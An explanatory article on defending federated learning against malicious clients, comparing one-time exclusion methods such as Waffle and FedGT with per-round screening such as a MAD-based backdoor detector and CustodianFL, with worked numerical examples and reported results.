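# Excluding attackers once or screening clients every round in federated learning

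## What can a federated learning server see, and what can it decide about a client?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay where they are, on phones, in cars or in hospitals. Each participating device or organisation, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server. The server combines the results into a new model and sends it out to clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph without collecting it.

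The server cannot check the data behind a contribution, so a malicious client can spoil the model for everybody by deliberately sending harmful results. Some defences remove suspects once, before training or near its start. Others judge clients repeatedly during training, and many designs combine the two approaches.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the scheme of McMahan and colleagues, federated averaging, the server begins round *t* by drawing a random sample of clients, the participating set $S_t$, and sending them the current model parameters $w_t$. Client *k* trains on its own $n_k$ examples and returns new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

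$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

A client's update is the change it proposes to the model, $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and averaging the updates is equivalent to averaging the models. Federated averaging remains the most widely used aggregation rule, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025).

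Suppose the model has a single parameter and three clients hold equal amounts of data. Client A sends an update of +0.2 and B sends +0.4. If C is honest and sends +0.3, the average is +0.3 and the parameter rises by that amount. If C sends −3.0 instead, the average is (0.2 + 0.4 − 3.0)/3 = −0.8, so the parameter falls even though two of the three clients sent positive updates.

C could have aimed for any other number just as easily. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one client who knows the other updates can make any fixed weighted sum equal any value it chooses. They remark that the server could cancel the effect by giving that client a weight of zero, but the server would have to know which client to pick.

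### Harmful updates and unusual ones

An attacker can enter a federation by adding fake clients or taking over real ones (*CARVY-FL*, 2026). Some attackers want to lower the model's overall accuracy, which the server can notice by testing the model on clean data. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally except on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, so overall accuracy hardly changes. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, where the client corrupts its training examples, from model poisoning, where it tampers with the training or the update itself. In both cases, the server receives the client's update as a list of numbers.

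If the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server learns only the sum of the updates and so cannot compare one client with another. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, and they recommended keeping updates only briefly. A defence that keeps a record of each client gives up some of that privacy. The record may also be short, since they expected a phone to join only a small number of rounds a day, when it was charging and on free wi-fi.

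Judging clients is difficult because honest ones differ. A phone's data reflect one person's habits, and a single client's data can be arbitrarily unrepresentative of the data as a whole. The literature calls such data heterogeneous, or non-IID. An honest client with rare data may send an update far from all the others, where a defender would look for an attacker.

The theory does not distinguish attackers from honest clients with unusual data. It defines a client as "Byzantine" if it may send anything, for whatever reason, and Blanchard and colleagues list skewed data and stalled processes among the causes. This definition is convenient for proving theorems but a problem in a real federation, because excluding a client with rare data also excludes data nobody else has. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) describes how fixed verdicts can permanently exclude honest clients with unusual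 data or a bad connection, while an attacker who imitates normal updates gets through.

### Replacing the average

One response is to combine the updates in a way that limits the effect of a few extreme values, without judging whether any client is an attacker. Four such rules recur in the literature. To illustrate them, we can add two honest clients to the example, D with +0.3 and E with +0.6, while C keeps sending −3.0. The four honest updates average +0.375, but the plain average of all five is −0.3.

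The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately, which here is +0.3. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed it together with the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. In a model with millions of parameters, the middle values come from different clients, so the combined update usually does not match any single client's.

The **trimmed mean** discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end, again parameter by parameter, and averages the rest. Trimming one value from each end removes −3.0 and +0.6, so the average is +0.3, but this excludes honest client E's value along with C's. The server also has to choose the fraction in advance, and if it trims less than the attackers' share, some of their values can remain in the average.

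**Krum**, Blanchard and colleagues' rule, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most *f* of the *n* updates are Byzantine. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n − f − 2* nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the lowest score. The score leaves out distant updates because colluding clients could otherwise submit a few extreme ones to shift the group's centre and place another of their own there. With *f* = 1, each client's score in the example uses its two nearest neighbours. D scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, C scores about 21, and the server adopts D's +0.3. The proof requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3, so Krum needs at least five clients to guarantee that it withstands one attacker.

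**Multi-Krum** averages the *m* updates with the lowest scores, so it discards less honest work than Krum. With *m* = 4 it returns +0.375, the honest average, but with *m* = 3 it also drops E and returns +0.3. Practitioners preferred it to Krum for years without a proof. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), for any *m* up to *n − f* and any *n* above 2*f*. The older condition was slightly stricter, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already relaxed it by counting one more neighbour.

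All four rules assume an honest majority, but even with one, their protection is limited. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the largest possible value of the squared distance between its output and the honest average, divided by the variance among the honest updates. For every rule, this worst-case ratio is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), which is one third with 20 Byzantine clients in 100 and 2 with 40. The possible error also grows with the honest variance, so the rules need honest clients to resemble one another. The earlier proofs by Blanchard and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues assumed that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

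Guarantees for robust aggregation require that fewer than half the clients in every participating set be malicious. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) calculates how often random sampling breaks this condition. By its formula, if 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, five or more of the ten will be malicious in about 2.5% of rounds. Over 100 independent rounds, the probability of this happening at least once is about 92%. Such a draw removes the guarantee but doesn't make damage certain, because the damage depends heavily on what the attackers send and how the honest updates are spread.

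A server with trustworthy data of its own doesn't need most clients to be honest. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), the server scores every update with its own loss function, a measure of prediction error, and keeps the best. The method assumes only one honest client per round, but the reliability of its scores depends on how well the server's data represents the clients' data.

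### When the evidence comes in and how long the verdict lasts

Detection methods classify clients as malicious or honest, while the median and the trimmed mean combine updates without classifying anyone. A system can use both approaches. *FLAegis* (2025) first excludes the clients it classifies as malicious, then applies a robust combining rule in case it missed some. If a server classifies clients, its designers have to decide when it gathers the evidence and how long each classification lasts.

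The evidence may come from before training, such as a summary of its data that each client sends. It may also come from the current round. In *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), the server computes a score for each participant and measures how far that score lies above the round's median. Defences like this one and Krum, which use only what clients sent in the current round, are memoryless. Evidence may also build up over many rounds, often in a reputation score that rises and falls with the client's record.

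A server's decisions about a client also vary in how long they last. A server can exclude a client's update in one round and select the same client again in the next. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) reduces a flagged client's weight for several rounds. *FedTrident* (2026), a system for vehicles that classify road conditions, lowers a client's rating after each bad round and raises it after each good one. The server blacklists a client whose rating falls below a minimum and never selects it again.

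| Evidence comes from | Verdict for one round | Verdict until the record improves | Verdict for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or at the start of training | – | – | One-time exclusion |
| The current round | Per-round screening | – | – |
| Several rounds | – | Soft exclusion | Ban |

Soft exclusion doesn't quite fit the grid because it also differs in severity. The server gives the suspect's updates less weight instead of removing them. The table shows its usual form, in which the weight depends on a reputation score, as in Younesi and colleagues' system. A server could also shrink an update based on evidence from one round.

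The cell for a permanent verdict based on one round's evidence is blank for good reason, since wrongful bans would accumulate. Suppose a test wrongly flags an honest client in 1% of rounds, independently. Under per-round screening, that client loses about 1% of its contributions. If a single flag meant a permanent ban, about 63% of honest clients would be banned after taking part in 100 rounds.

### What it means to "know" the attackers

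Researchers who run an experiment plant the attackers themselves, so they know exactly which clients are malicious. This lets them include an oracle, an imaginary defence that is told the answer. Licciardi, Leo and Carbone (2026), in *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, use one as their upper bound: federated averaging on the honest clients alone. It reaches 75.5% accuracy on FashionMNIST, 50.3% on CIFAR-10 and 17.0% on CIFAR-100, three standard collections of images. A real detector can then be judged by how close it comes. (The last figure is also a reminder that a federation free of attackers can still produce a poor model.)

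Defences differ in how much privileged knowledge they assume. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests an oracle defence that is given the exact backdoor trigger, and reports the result only as an upper bound. Other methods assume that their privileged knowledge will be available. *FedSV* (2025) compares itself with a variant of Multi-Krum that needs knowledge of the malicious clients, and calls that assumption unrealistic. Even ordinary Krum requires a value for *f*. *WASA* (Licciardi, 2026) objects that detectors trained on labelled examples require advance knowledge of the kinds of attack to expect.

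A server in operation has no such labels. The unlearning-based detector described above uses a fixed threshold, set from development runs without attackers. When a paper reports what happens after the server removes "known" attackers, it matters whether an oracle or a detector supplied the list, because the clients a detector flags are only suspected attackers.

### Counting the mistakes

Three measures describe how well a detector identifies malicious clients. **Precision** is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. **Recall** is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags. The **false positive rate** is the share of honest clients that it flags. If a detector flags 36 of 40 malicious clients and 6 of 60 honest ones, its precision is 36/42 (86%), its recall is 36/40 (90%), and its false positive rate is 6/60 (10%).

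Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are. If only 50 of 1,000 clients are malicious, the same detector, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, flags 45 attackers and 95 honest clients, and its precision falls to 32%. Experiments with 40% attackers therefore overstate the precision a detector would have in a federation where attackers are rare.

A detector with perfect precision can still miss many attackers. In a test on text data with 40 attackers among 100 clients, Licciardi and colleagues report a precision of 1.0 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.73. The detector therefore accused no honest clients but had a recall of only about 57%, which left about 17 attackers in the federation.

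When no attackers are present, every flag is a false positive. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) includes this case. Without added noise, FLDetector, which checks each client's updates against past behaviour, wrongly flagged 35% of clients, and a filter called FLAME wrongly flagged 43%. Two other detectors in the same comparison made no mistakes.

A defence's measured success also depends on whether researchers count updates or rounds. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) reports that, in tests of the FedMAST defence, the server rejected 92.27% of the malicious updates from one attack. But it rejected all the malicious updates and none of the honest ones in only 9.39% of the rounds with an active attacker.

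## Can attackers be found and removed before training starts?

Before the first round, the server has no updates to compare, so it needs other evidence to screen clients. In Waffle, a system by Licciardi and colleagues, each client sends the server a short numerical summary of its training data, and the server excludes clients whose summaries look corrupted. Training then starts with the remaining clients.

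Waffle is designed for networks of sensors and other small devices. In its main experiments, the malicious clients blur their images or add random noise to them, which a worn or badly calibrated camera could also do by accident.

### Training a detector on invented clients

A classifier that separates honest from malicious clients needs labelled examples of both, which a real federation doesn't supply. The server therefore invents them:

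1. It takes a public dataset of the same kind as the clients' data, for instance images of the same size, and corrupts about half of it with noise or blur of random strength.
2. It deals the images out to fictitious clients, half of whom get clean data and half corrupted data.
3. It computes a summary for each fictitious client and trains a small neural network to tell the two groups apart. It does this 100 times over, with new fictitious clients each time.
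4. Each real client computes the same kind of summary on its own device and sends it once.
5. The server classifies the summaries and excludes the clients that come out as malicious.

The public images and the clients' images can show different objects. Licciardi and colleagues argue that noise and blur change textures and edges in much the same way whatever the picture shows.

### What the summary contains

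The client first runs a principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which its data vary most. For images, each pattern $v_i$ is itself an image, and a number $\lambda_i$ gives the variance along it. The client keeps the *r* strongest patterns and blends them, weighting each by its share of the variance:

$$\hat{x}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}\, v_i$$

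Suppose a client keeps two patterns with variances 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the client adds independent noise of variance 4 to every pixel, both variances rise by 4, to 7 and 5, and the weights become 0.58 and 0.42. Blur has a different effect because it smooths the patterns themselves.

The client then applies one of two transforms to the blend and sends the result. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Blur weakens the high frequencies and noise strengthens them, so both are detectable, but slightly warping the image can also change the high frequencies a lot. The wavelet scattering transform filters the image with short, localised waves at several scales and angles, takes absolute values, and averages the result over small neighbourhoods, so small shifts and distortions change the output only a little. The averaging also discards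 information, which makes the original hard to reconstruct.

### How many attackers get through

Licciardi and colleagues tested both versions on 100 clients and reported precision and recall. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of clients.

| Attackers among 100 clients | Dataset | Wavelet: attackers left | Wavelet: honest clients removed | Fourier: attackers left | Fourier: honest clients removed |
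|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | FashionMNIST | 17 | 1 | 12 | 19 |
| 40 | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 40 | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 53 |
| 90 | FashionMNIST | 46 | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| 90 | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With 40 attackers, the wavelet version does best on CIFAR-10, where its recall of 92.9% leaves about three of them. The number left matters for any robust rule the server applies afterwards. The server draws ten of the 100 clients each round, and five or more of the ten would be malicious in about 36% of rounds if all 40 attackers stayed, but never if only three did. On FashionMNIST, recall is only 58.2%, which leaves about 17 attackers.

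With 90 attackers and ten honest clients, the wavelet version has a precision of 100% on all three datasets, meaning that it removes no honest clients. But it leaves about 15 attackers on CIFAR-10 and 46 on FashionMNIST. Attackers are still the majority on both, so a median or a trimmed mean still has no robustness guarantee.

The Fourier version catches more attackers in all six cases, and Licciardi and colleagues remark that high recall is often desirable in this task. Its price is very high. On CIFAR-100 with 40 attackers it throws out about 53 of the 60 honest clients, and with 90 attackers it throws out essentially every honest client on both CIFAR datasets. (One of its results is uncertain: for CIFAR-10 with 40 attackers, the reported accuracy of 67% would imply about 31 honest clients removed, where the reported precision implies 17.)

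### Does removing them improve the model?

Removing a client also removes its contribution to the average, and an average over fewer updates is noisier. Licciardi and colleagues work out when the exchange pays. Let *B* honest clients send updates with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and *M* malicious ones send updates with variance $\sigma_m^2$, all independent. Averaging everybody gives a variance of $(B\sigma_b^2 + M\sigma_m^2)/(B+M)^2$, while averaging the honest clients alone gives $\sigma_b^2/B$. The second is smaller when

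$$\sigma_m^2 > \left(2 + \frac{M}{B}\right)\sigma_b^2$$

With 40 attackers among 100 clients, removing the attackers makes the average update less noisy only if the malicious updates have more than 2.67 times the variance of the honest ones. With 90 attackers the factor is 11, because an average of only ten honest updates is noisy, and adding even much noisier updates can reduce its variance.

This condition covers attackers whose updates have the same mean as honest updates. If the means differ, the plain average shifts by *M*/(*B* + *M*) of the difference, and removing the attackers eliminates that shift regardless of the variances. Both results assume that the server removes exactly the malicious clients and that all honest updates share one mean, so they don't account for honest clients removed by mistake or for differences between honest clients' data.

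The measured gains are small. The table gives test accuracy in percent with error bars of two standard deviations.

| Dataset | Honest clients only | Plain averaging, attackers present | After Waffle, Fourier | After Waffle, wavelet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 75.5 ± 1.7 | 73.7 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.1 | 74.9 ± 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.3 ± 0.5 | 48.7 ± 1.3 | 47.1 ± 0.4 | 49.6 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.0 ± 1.3 | 16.4 ± 0.1 | 11.6 ± 0.2 | 16.5 ± 1.0 |

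The wavelet version gains 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 percentage points, all with overlapping error bars. It could hardly have gained much more, because the attacks lowered plain averaging's scores by only 1.8, 1.6 and 0.6 points. Some of the defences lowered scores more than the attacks did. On CIFAR-100, Krum without any detector scored 10.1% and the Fourier version scored 11.6%, against 16.4% for the undefended average. The Fourier version's low score is consistent with the head count above, since it removed most of the honest clients.

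Licciardi and colleagues also say that Waffle improves every combining rule they paired it with, but in some of their tests it did not. Krum on FashionMNIST, for example, fell from 73.8% to 70.2% when the wavelet version of Waffle filtered the clients first.

Two further tests are more encouraging. In one, the attackers blacked out half of each image in small blocks, a kind of corruption absent from the detector's training. The wavelet version detected them almost perfectly, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 16.9 ± 0.1, half a point above plain averaging. The undefended figures for this attack are identical to those for noise and blur, down to the error bars, so one set may have been carried over from the other. In the other test, the text task, the attackers scrambled the numerical representations of words and added noise, which lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 38.5%. Waffle raised it to 42.7%,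 recovering about two thirds of the loss, despite missing many of the attackers.

### Attacks and honest clients that the summary misrepresents

Waffle's summary describes the inputs in a client's dataset but not the labels, so a client that labels every horse as a deer sends the same summary as an honest client with the same images. The summary also can't reveal tampering with the model update, because that leaves the data unchanged. Licciardi and colleagues list model poisoning, backdoors and fake clients as future work, and recommend Waffle as a first layer before other defences.

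The check also depends on clients reporting truthfully. Each client computes its own summary, and nothing in the protocol ties that summary to the data the client later trains on. Truthful reporting is a reasonable assumption for a client with a faulty sensor but a weak one for a deliberate attacker. Other detectors also rely on self-reported numbers. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, a malicious client falsifies the loss it reports, and the server detects abrupt jumps from one round to the next. With a single report before training, the server has no earlier reports to compare it with.

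Honest clients with unusual data are a third difficulty, which the experiments barely test. Licciardi and colleagues gave all clients nearly the same mix of classes, on the grounds that class imbalance doesn't affect Waffle. Later work gives some reason to doubt this, because the summaries of honest clients evidently differ enough to sort them by. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (Licciardi, 2026) uses almost the same summary, with the average image added, to group honest clients with similar data and train a separate model for each group. On landmark photographs divided by photographer, this reached 51.8% accuracy, against 44.4% for the best earlier grouping method.

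Waffle would not necessarily misclassify such clients, since its detector learns to recognise corruption in particular. But the summary can't distinguish a hospital whose old scanner produces soft images from one that has blurred its data. Small clients are also at risk. In the error bound that Licciardi proves for the summary, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so it is twice as large for a client with a quarter of the data. Another part of the bound comes from shifts and distortions in the data, and more examples don't reduce it.

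### Secure aggregation hides who sent what

To catch mislabelled data or a manipulated update, the server has to look at what clients send during training. Many federations use secure aggregation to stop the server from seeing individual updates, because it can partly reconstruct a client's data from them.

In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Take clients A, B and C from the first example, with updates of +0.2, +0.4 and −3.0. A and B share the number 5, A and C share 2, and B and C share 4. A sends 0.2 + 5 + 2 = 7.2, B sends 0.4 − 5 + 4 = −0.6, and C sends −3.0 − 2 − 4 = −9.0. The secrets cancel in the total, which is −2.4. Real protocols draw the secrets from so large a range that a masked update reveals nothing. The server can detect that the average of −0.8 is making the model worse, but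 it cannot tell that C is responsible.

Krum and every other method that compares individual updates therefore stop working. One cryptographic workaround is *VFEFL* (2025), in which clients encrypt their models and attach proofs to them. It needs at least two honest clients to stay secure. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) is simpler and lets the server see the summed updates of small groups of clients.

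### Finding one client from group results

Group testing is an old method of screening many people for a disease with few tests. A laboratory pools several samples and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears everyone in the pool. If the pools overlap, the pattern of positive results can indicate who is ill.

Take six clients, A to F, in four groups of three:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
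| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Secure aggregation gives the server one combined model per group, and the server tests each model for contamination. If D is the only attacker, groups 2 and 3 test positive. Groups 1 and 4 test negative, which clears A, B, C, E and F, so four tests identify D among the six clients.

With two attackers, the results may be ambiguous. If A and D are malicious, groups 1, 2 and 3 test positive, and group 4 tests negative, which clears C, E and F. A, B and D remain suspects, and any two of them would produce the same results, so the server can't tell that B is honest. If C and D are malicious, all four groups test positive and the server can't clear anyone.

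Overlap between groups also reduces privacy somewhat. The server can use the four sums to calculate group 1 − group 2 + group 3 − group 4, which leaves only twice the difference between B's model and E's. The clients are therefore only as well hidden as in a secure sum of two, even though every group has three members. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that, in general, the protection equals that of secure aggregation over *r* clients, where *r* is the smallest number of clients left in any such combination. They take their groups from error-correcting codes, which engineers designed for the related problem of locating transmission errors.

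The main experiments have 15 clients in eight groups of four, with *r* = 4. To test the groups, the server measures how well each group's combined model performs on 100 labelled examples of its own, computes a number that describes the model's weights, and clusters the groups by these two values. It declares the best-performing cluster clean and the rest contaminated. At least one group therefore always passes, even if all eight contain attackers.

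Because the tests make mistakes, the decoder uses probabilities. It assumes that each test is wrong 5% of the time and scores each client by how well the eight results fit with that client being malicious. One version of FedGT flags every client whose score is above a threshold. The other estimates the number of attackers from the number of clean groups and flags that many clients, starting with the highest scores.

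### Results with 15 clients

FedGT needs trained models to test, so it runs slightly later than Waffle. Xhemrishi and colleagues ran it once, in the first round for handwritten digits and in the fifth for their other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019. ISIC2019 contains photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers divided among clients by the imaging system that took them, so the clients' data differ in amount, appearance and mix of diagnoses.

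In the targeted attack, malicious clients relabel horses as deer, or melanomas as harmless moles. The table shows the results in percent, with standard deviations, when five of the 15 clients are attackers. Balanced accuracy gives each diagnosis equal weight, however rare it is.

| Measure | No defence | FedGT, threshold | FedGT, counting | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses classified as deer | 38.4 ± 6.5 | 5.3 ± 1.2 | 18.6 ± 7.9 | 3.7 ± 0.4 |
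| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 76.5 ± 0.5 | 79.5 ± 0.8 | 80.5 ± 0.1 |
| Melanomas classified as moles | 38.7 ± 3.6 | 17.7 ± 0.9 | 22.7 ± 0.6 | 20.0 ± 1.9 |
| Balanced accuracy, ISIC2019 | 60.3 ± 1.4 | 54.9 ± 2.9 | 61.4 ± 0.2 | 61.0 ± 0.4 |

These attacks do far more harm than Waffle's noise and blur, so a defence has more room to help. The threshold version nearly eliminates the attack on CIFAR-10, but it also removes honest clients, and overall accuracy ends up below that of the undefended model. In a cruder attack, where malicious clients shifted every label by one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 49.1% without a defence. The threshold version restored it to 76.8%, compared with 78.5% for a robust combining rule that works under secure aggregation and 80.9% for the oracle.

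On the skin images, the model misclassifies fewer melanomas with the threshold version than with the oracle. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to FedGT removing, along with the attackers, honest clients whose extreme data push the model towards certain diagnoses. A run without attackers supports this explanation, since both versions of FedGT still reduced the share of melanomas classified as moles from about 26% to 16%. Balanced accuracy also fell in that run, from 63.3% to 60.7% with the threshold version and to 62.9% with the counting version.

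The design of the test probably contributed. For targeted attacks, the server scored each group by its performance on the class under attack, which favoured groups that recognised melanomas well. In practice, the server's operator wouldn't know which class was under attack, although Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest the server could monitor every class. Either way, FedGT measures whether a group's model is useful to the server, and an honest client with rare data can fail that test. On the skin images, the group tests were wrong 19.5% of the time in the targeted attack, nearly four times the error rate set in the decoder.

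The method also needs attackers to be fairly rare. With this grouping, the chance that they contaminate all eight groups stays within 20% only if there are at most five of them. In a larger test with 30 clients in 12 groups of six, the threshold version came close to the oracle when six clients were attackers. In the journal version, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2025) limit the threat to clients whose data were corrupted before training began. They consider this realistic for banks and hospitals, where an outsider is unlikely to control the training itself. Neither method was built to handle a client that passes its check and turns malicious later.

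### What a single check saves, and what it gives up

In Waffle, each client sends a 16-number summary once, which adds practically nothing to what it sends during training. In the experiments, a client takes part in about 50 of the 500 rounds, so with a million-parameter model it sends about 50 million numbers.

Licciardi and colleagues contrast removing attackers before training with detectors such as FLDetector, which need several rounds of updates to identify attackers. Early removal compares less favourably with Krum, which uses only the updates that clients already send. Its savings over Krum come from no longer exchanging models with the excluded clients or screening updates on the server.

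The client's largest computation is the principal component analysis, where the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of values per image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the analysis takes about 29 billion steps, which is manageable for a one-off calculation. At 224 by 224 pixels, it would take nearly 118,000 times as many steps, and the client would need an approximate method that finds only the strongest patterns.

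The simplest way to measure FedGT's overhead is to count the models clients send. Fifteen clients training for 30 rounds send 450 models. Testing once, with eight groups of four clients, adds 32 models, or 7%. Testing in every round would bring the total to 1,410. The robust rule that did well against the shifted labels triples the normal traffic in every round, for a total of 1,350.

But a single test gives the server much less evidence than repeated tests do. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) compared one FedGT test with a test in every round after the first, using new groups each time and adding up the evidence. The table gives F1 scores for five attackers among 15 clients.

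| Data | One test | A test in every round |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar clients | 0.58 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, heterogeneous clients | 0.44 ± 0.17 | 0.50 ± 0.19 |
| ISIC2019 | 0.44 ± 0.25 | 0.61 ± 0.19 |

The figures for one test overstate how well it works because they come from whichever round gave the best result. Repetition helps a great deal when clients are alike and much less when they differ. It helped only when the groups changed.

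Changing the groups can weaken privacy. Late in training, a client's model changes little between rounds, so the server can combine group sums from neighbouring rounds almost as if they came from the same round. Groups that hide every client's model within a single round may therefore expose some models when two rounds are combined. Designing groups that avoid this is still an open problem.

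## How does screening in every round work, and when does it break down?

In most defences that screen updates every round, the server scores each update, finds the centre and spread of the scores, and excludes updates whose scores are too far from the centre. It starts again in the next round with that round's participants.

### One round with seven scores

Suppose seven clients take part in a round and their updates get the scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 4.0, where a higher score is more suspicious. The median is 1.3. The distances from it are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.7, and their median, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 0.2. The detector in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* uses these two numbers to standardise each score $v_i$:

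$$z_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{v_i - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}\right\}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The server rejects every update with a $z_i$ above 2.03. Here the denominator is 0.30, so the score of 1.6 gives a $z_i$ of 1.0 and passes, while the score of 4.0 gives 9.1 and fails. Scores at or below the median always pass, so the server accepts at least half of the clients every round.

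The mean and standard deviation would have done worse. The score of 4.0 raises the mean to 1.66 and the standard deviation to 1.05, so it is only 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. No score among *n* can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.27 for seven scores. A rule that removes scores more than three standard deviations above the mean would therefore never remove a client from a round of seven. The median and MAD avoid this problem as long as the extreme scores are a minority.

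To compute the detector's score for each client's model, the server trains the model for 12 steps to do worse on ten correctly labelled images and records how far the loss rises. The loss tends to rise more in models with a backdoor. The training also disturbs some running averages that many image models keep, so the server resets these before it measures the loss. In a comparison at matched false positive rates, resetting them raised recall from 84% to 94% and cut the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants, from 29% to 0.8%.

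In the main test, four of 20 clients were malicious and all 20 took part in every round. Averaged over six backdoor attacks, the attack success rate was 99.3% without a defence, 0.5% with the detector and 0.3% with an oracle. The detector had a recall of 95.2% and wrongly rejected 1.65% of honest clients, close to the 2% its designers aimed for when setting the threshold. But when they used it on a different dataset and kind of network with the same settings, the attack success rate was 26%.

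### CustodianFL: check first, screen if necessary

Screening a round without attackers can only do harm, and most rounds in a real federation probably have none. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces CustodianFL, which first runs a check that takes little compute and screens the round only if the check finds something suspicious.

The check measures the cosine similarity between models, treating each model as a long vector of numbers:

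$$S(w_i, w_r) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_r}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_r\rVert}$$

The server compares each client's new model with the last global model and with the model the same client sent earlier. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If any similarity is below a threshold, 0.5 in the recommended setting, the server screens every client in the round. It always screens the first round, when there are no earlier models to compare. To save work, it looks only at the second-to-last layer, which in one of the test networks holds 7,936 of 1.2 million parameters.

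With four attackers among ten clients, the check succeeded at least 93% of the time. If the check misses an attack, the filter doesn't run and the server averages every update.

The filter scores each client by the distance between its model and the last global model. The server computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these distances and removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ. Han and colleagues call this the three-sigma rule, because 99.7% of a normal distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean. If the scores are normal, the probability of removing an honest client is at most

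$$P(\text{score} > \mu + \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\, e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

The bound is 0.15% for λ = 3 and 2.7% for λ = 2. However, λ = 0.5 worked best in the paper's tests and became the default. At that value, the bound is 70%, and the exact probability under a normal distribution is 31%.

λ had to be as low as 0.5 because there is a limit to how far outliers can lie above the mean. In a round of ten clients, the default in these experiments, no score can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, so a true three-sigma filter would never remove a client. If four of the ten are attackers, their scores cannot all be more than 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The attackers also raise the mean, which leaves the honest clients safely below it. Against attackers who sent random weights, the filter with λ = 0.5 removed every malicious model and no honest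 ones.

Without attackers, honest clients lose that protection. If their scores were normally distributed, a filter with λ = 0.5 would remove about three of every ten. Honest clients therefore depend on the first check to keep the filter off. The normality assumption is also doubtful when data are heterogeneous. Han and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem, especially for 30 or more clients, but that theorem applies to sums and averages, so adding clients doesn't make their individual scores normal.

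### Proving that the server followed the procedure

Clients normally have to trust that the server ran the defence as promised. In CustodianFL, the server issues a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic certificate that it performed a calculation correctly. Clients can verify the certificate without seeing one another's models.

The server must first express the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. For a square root, the server supplies the answer and the proof checks it. If the answer for 10 is 3, the proof confirms that 3² is at most 10 and 4² is at least 10. To check that two large matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C*, the proof compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv* for a random vector *v*. This takes far fewer steps than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong *C* would almost certainly fail.

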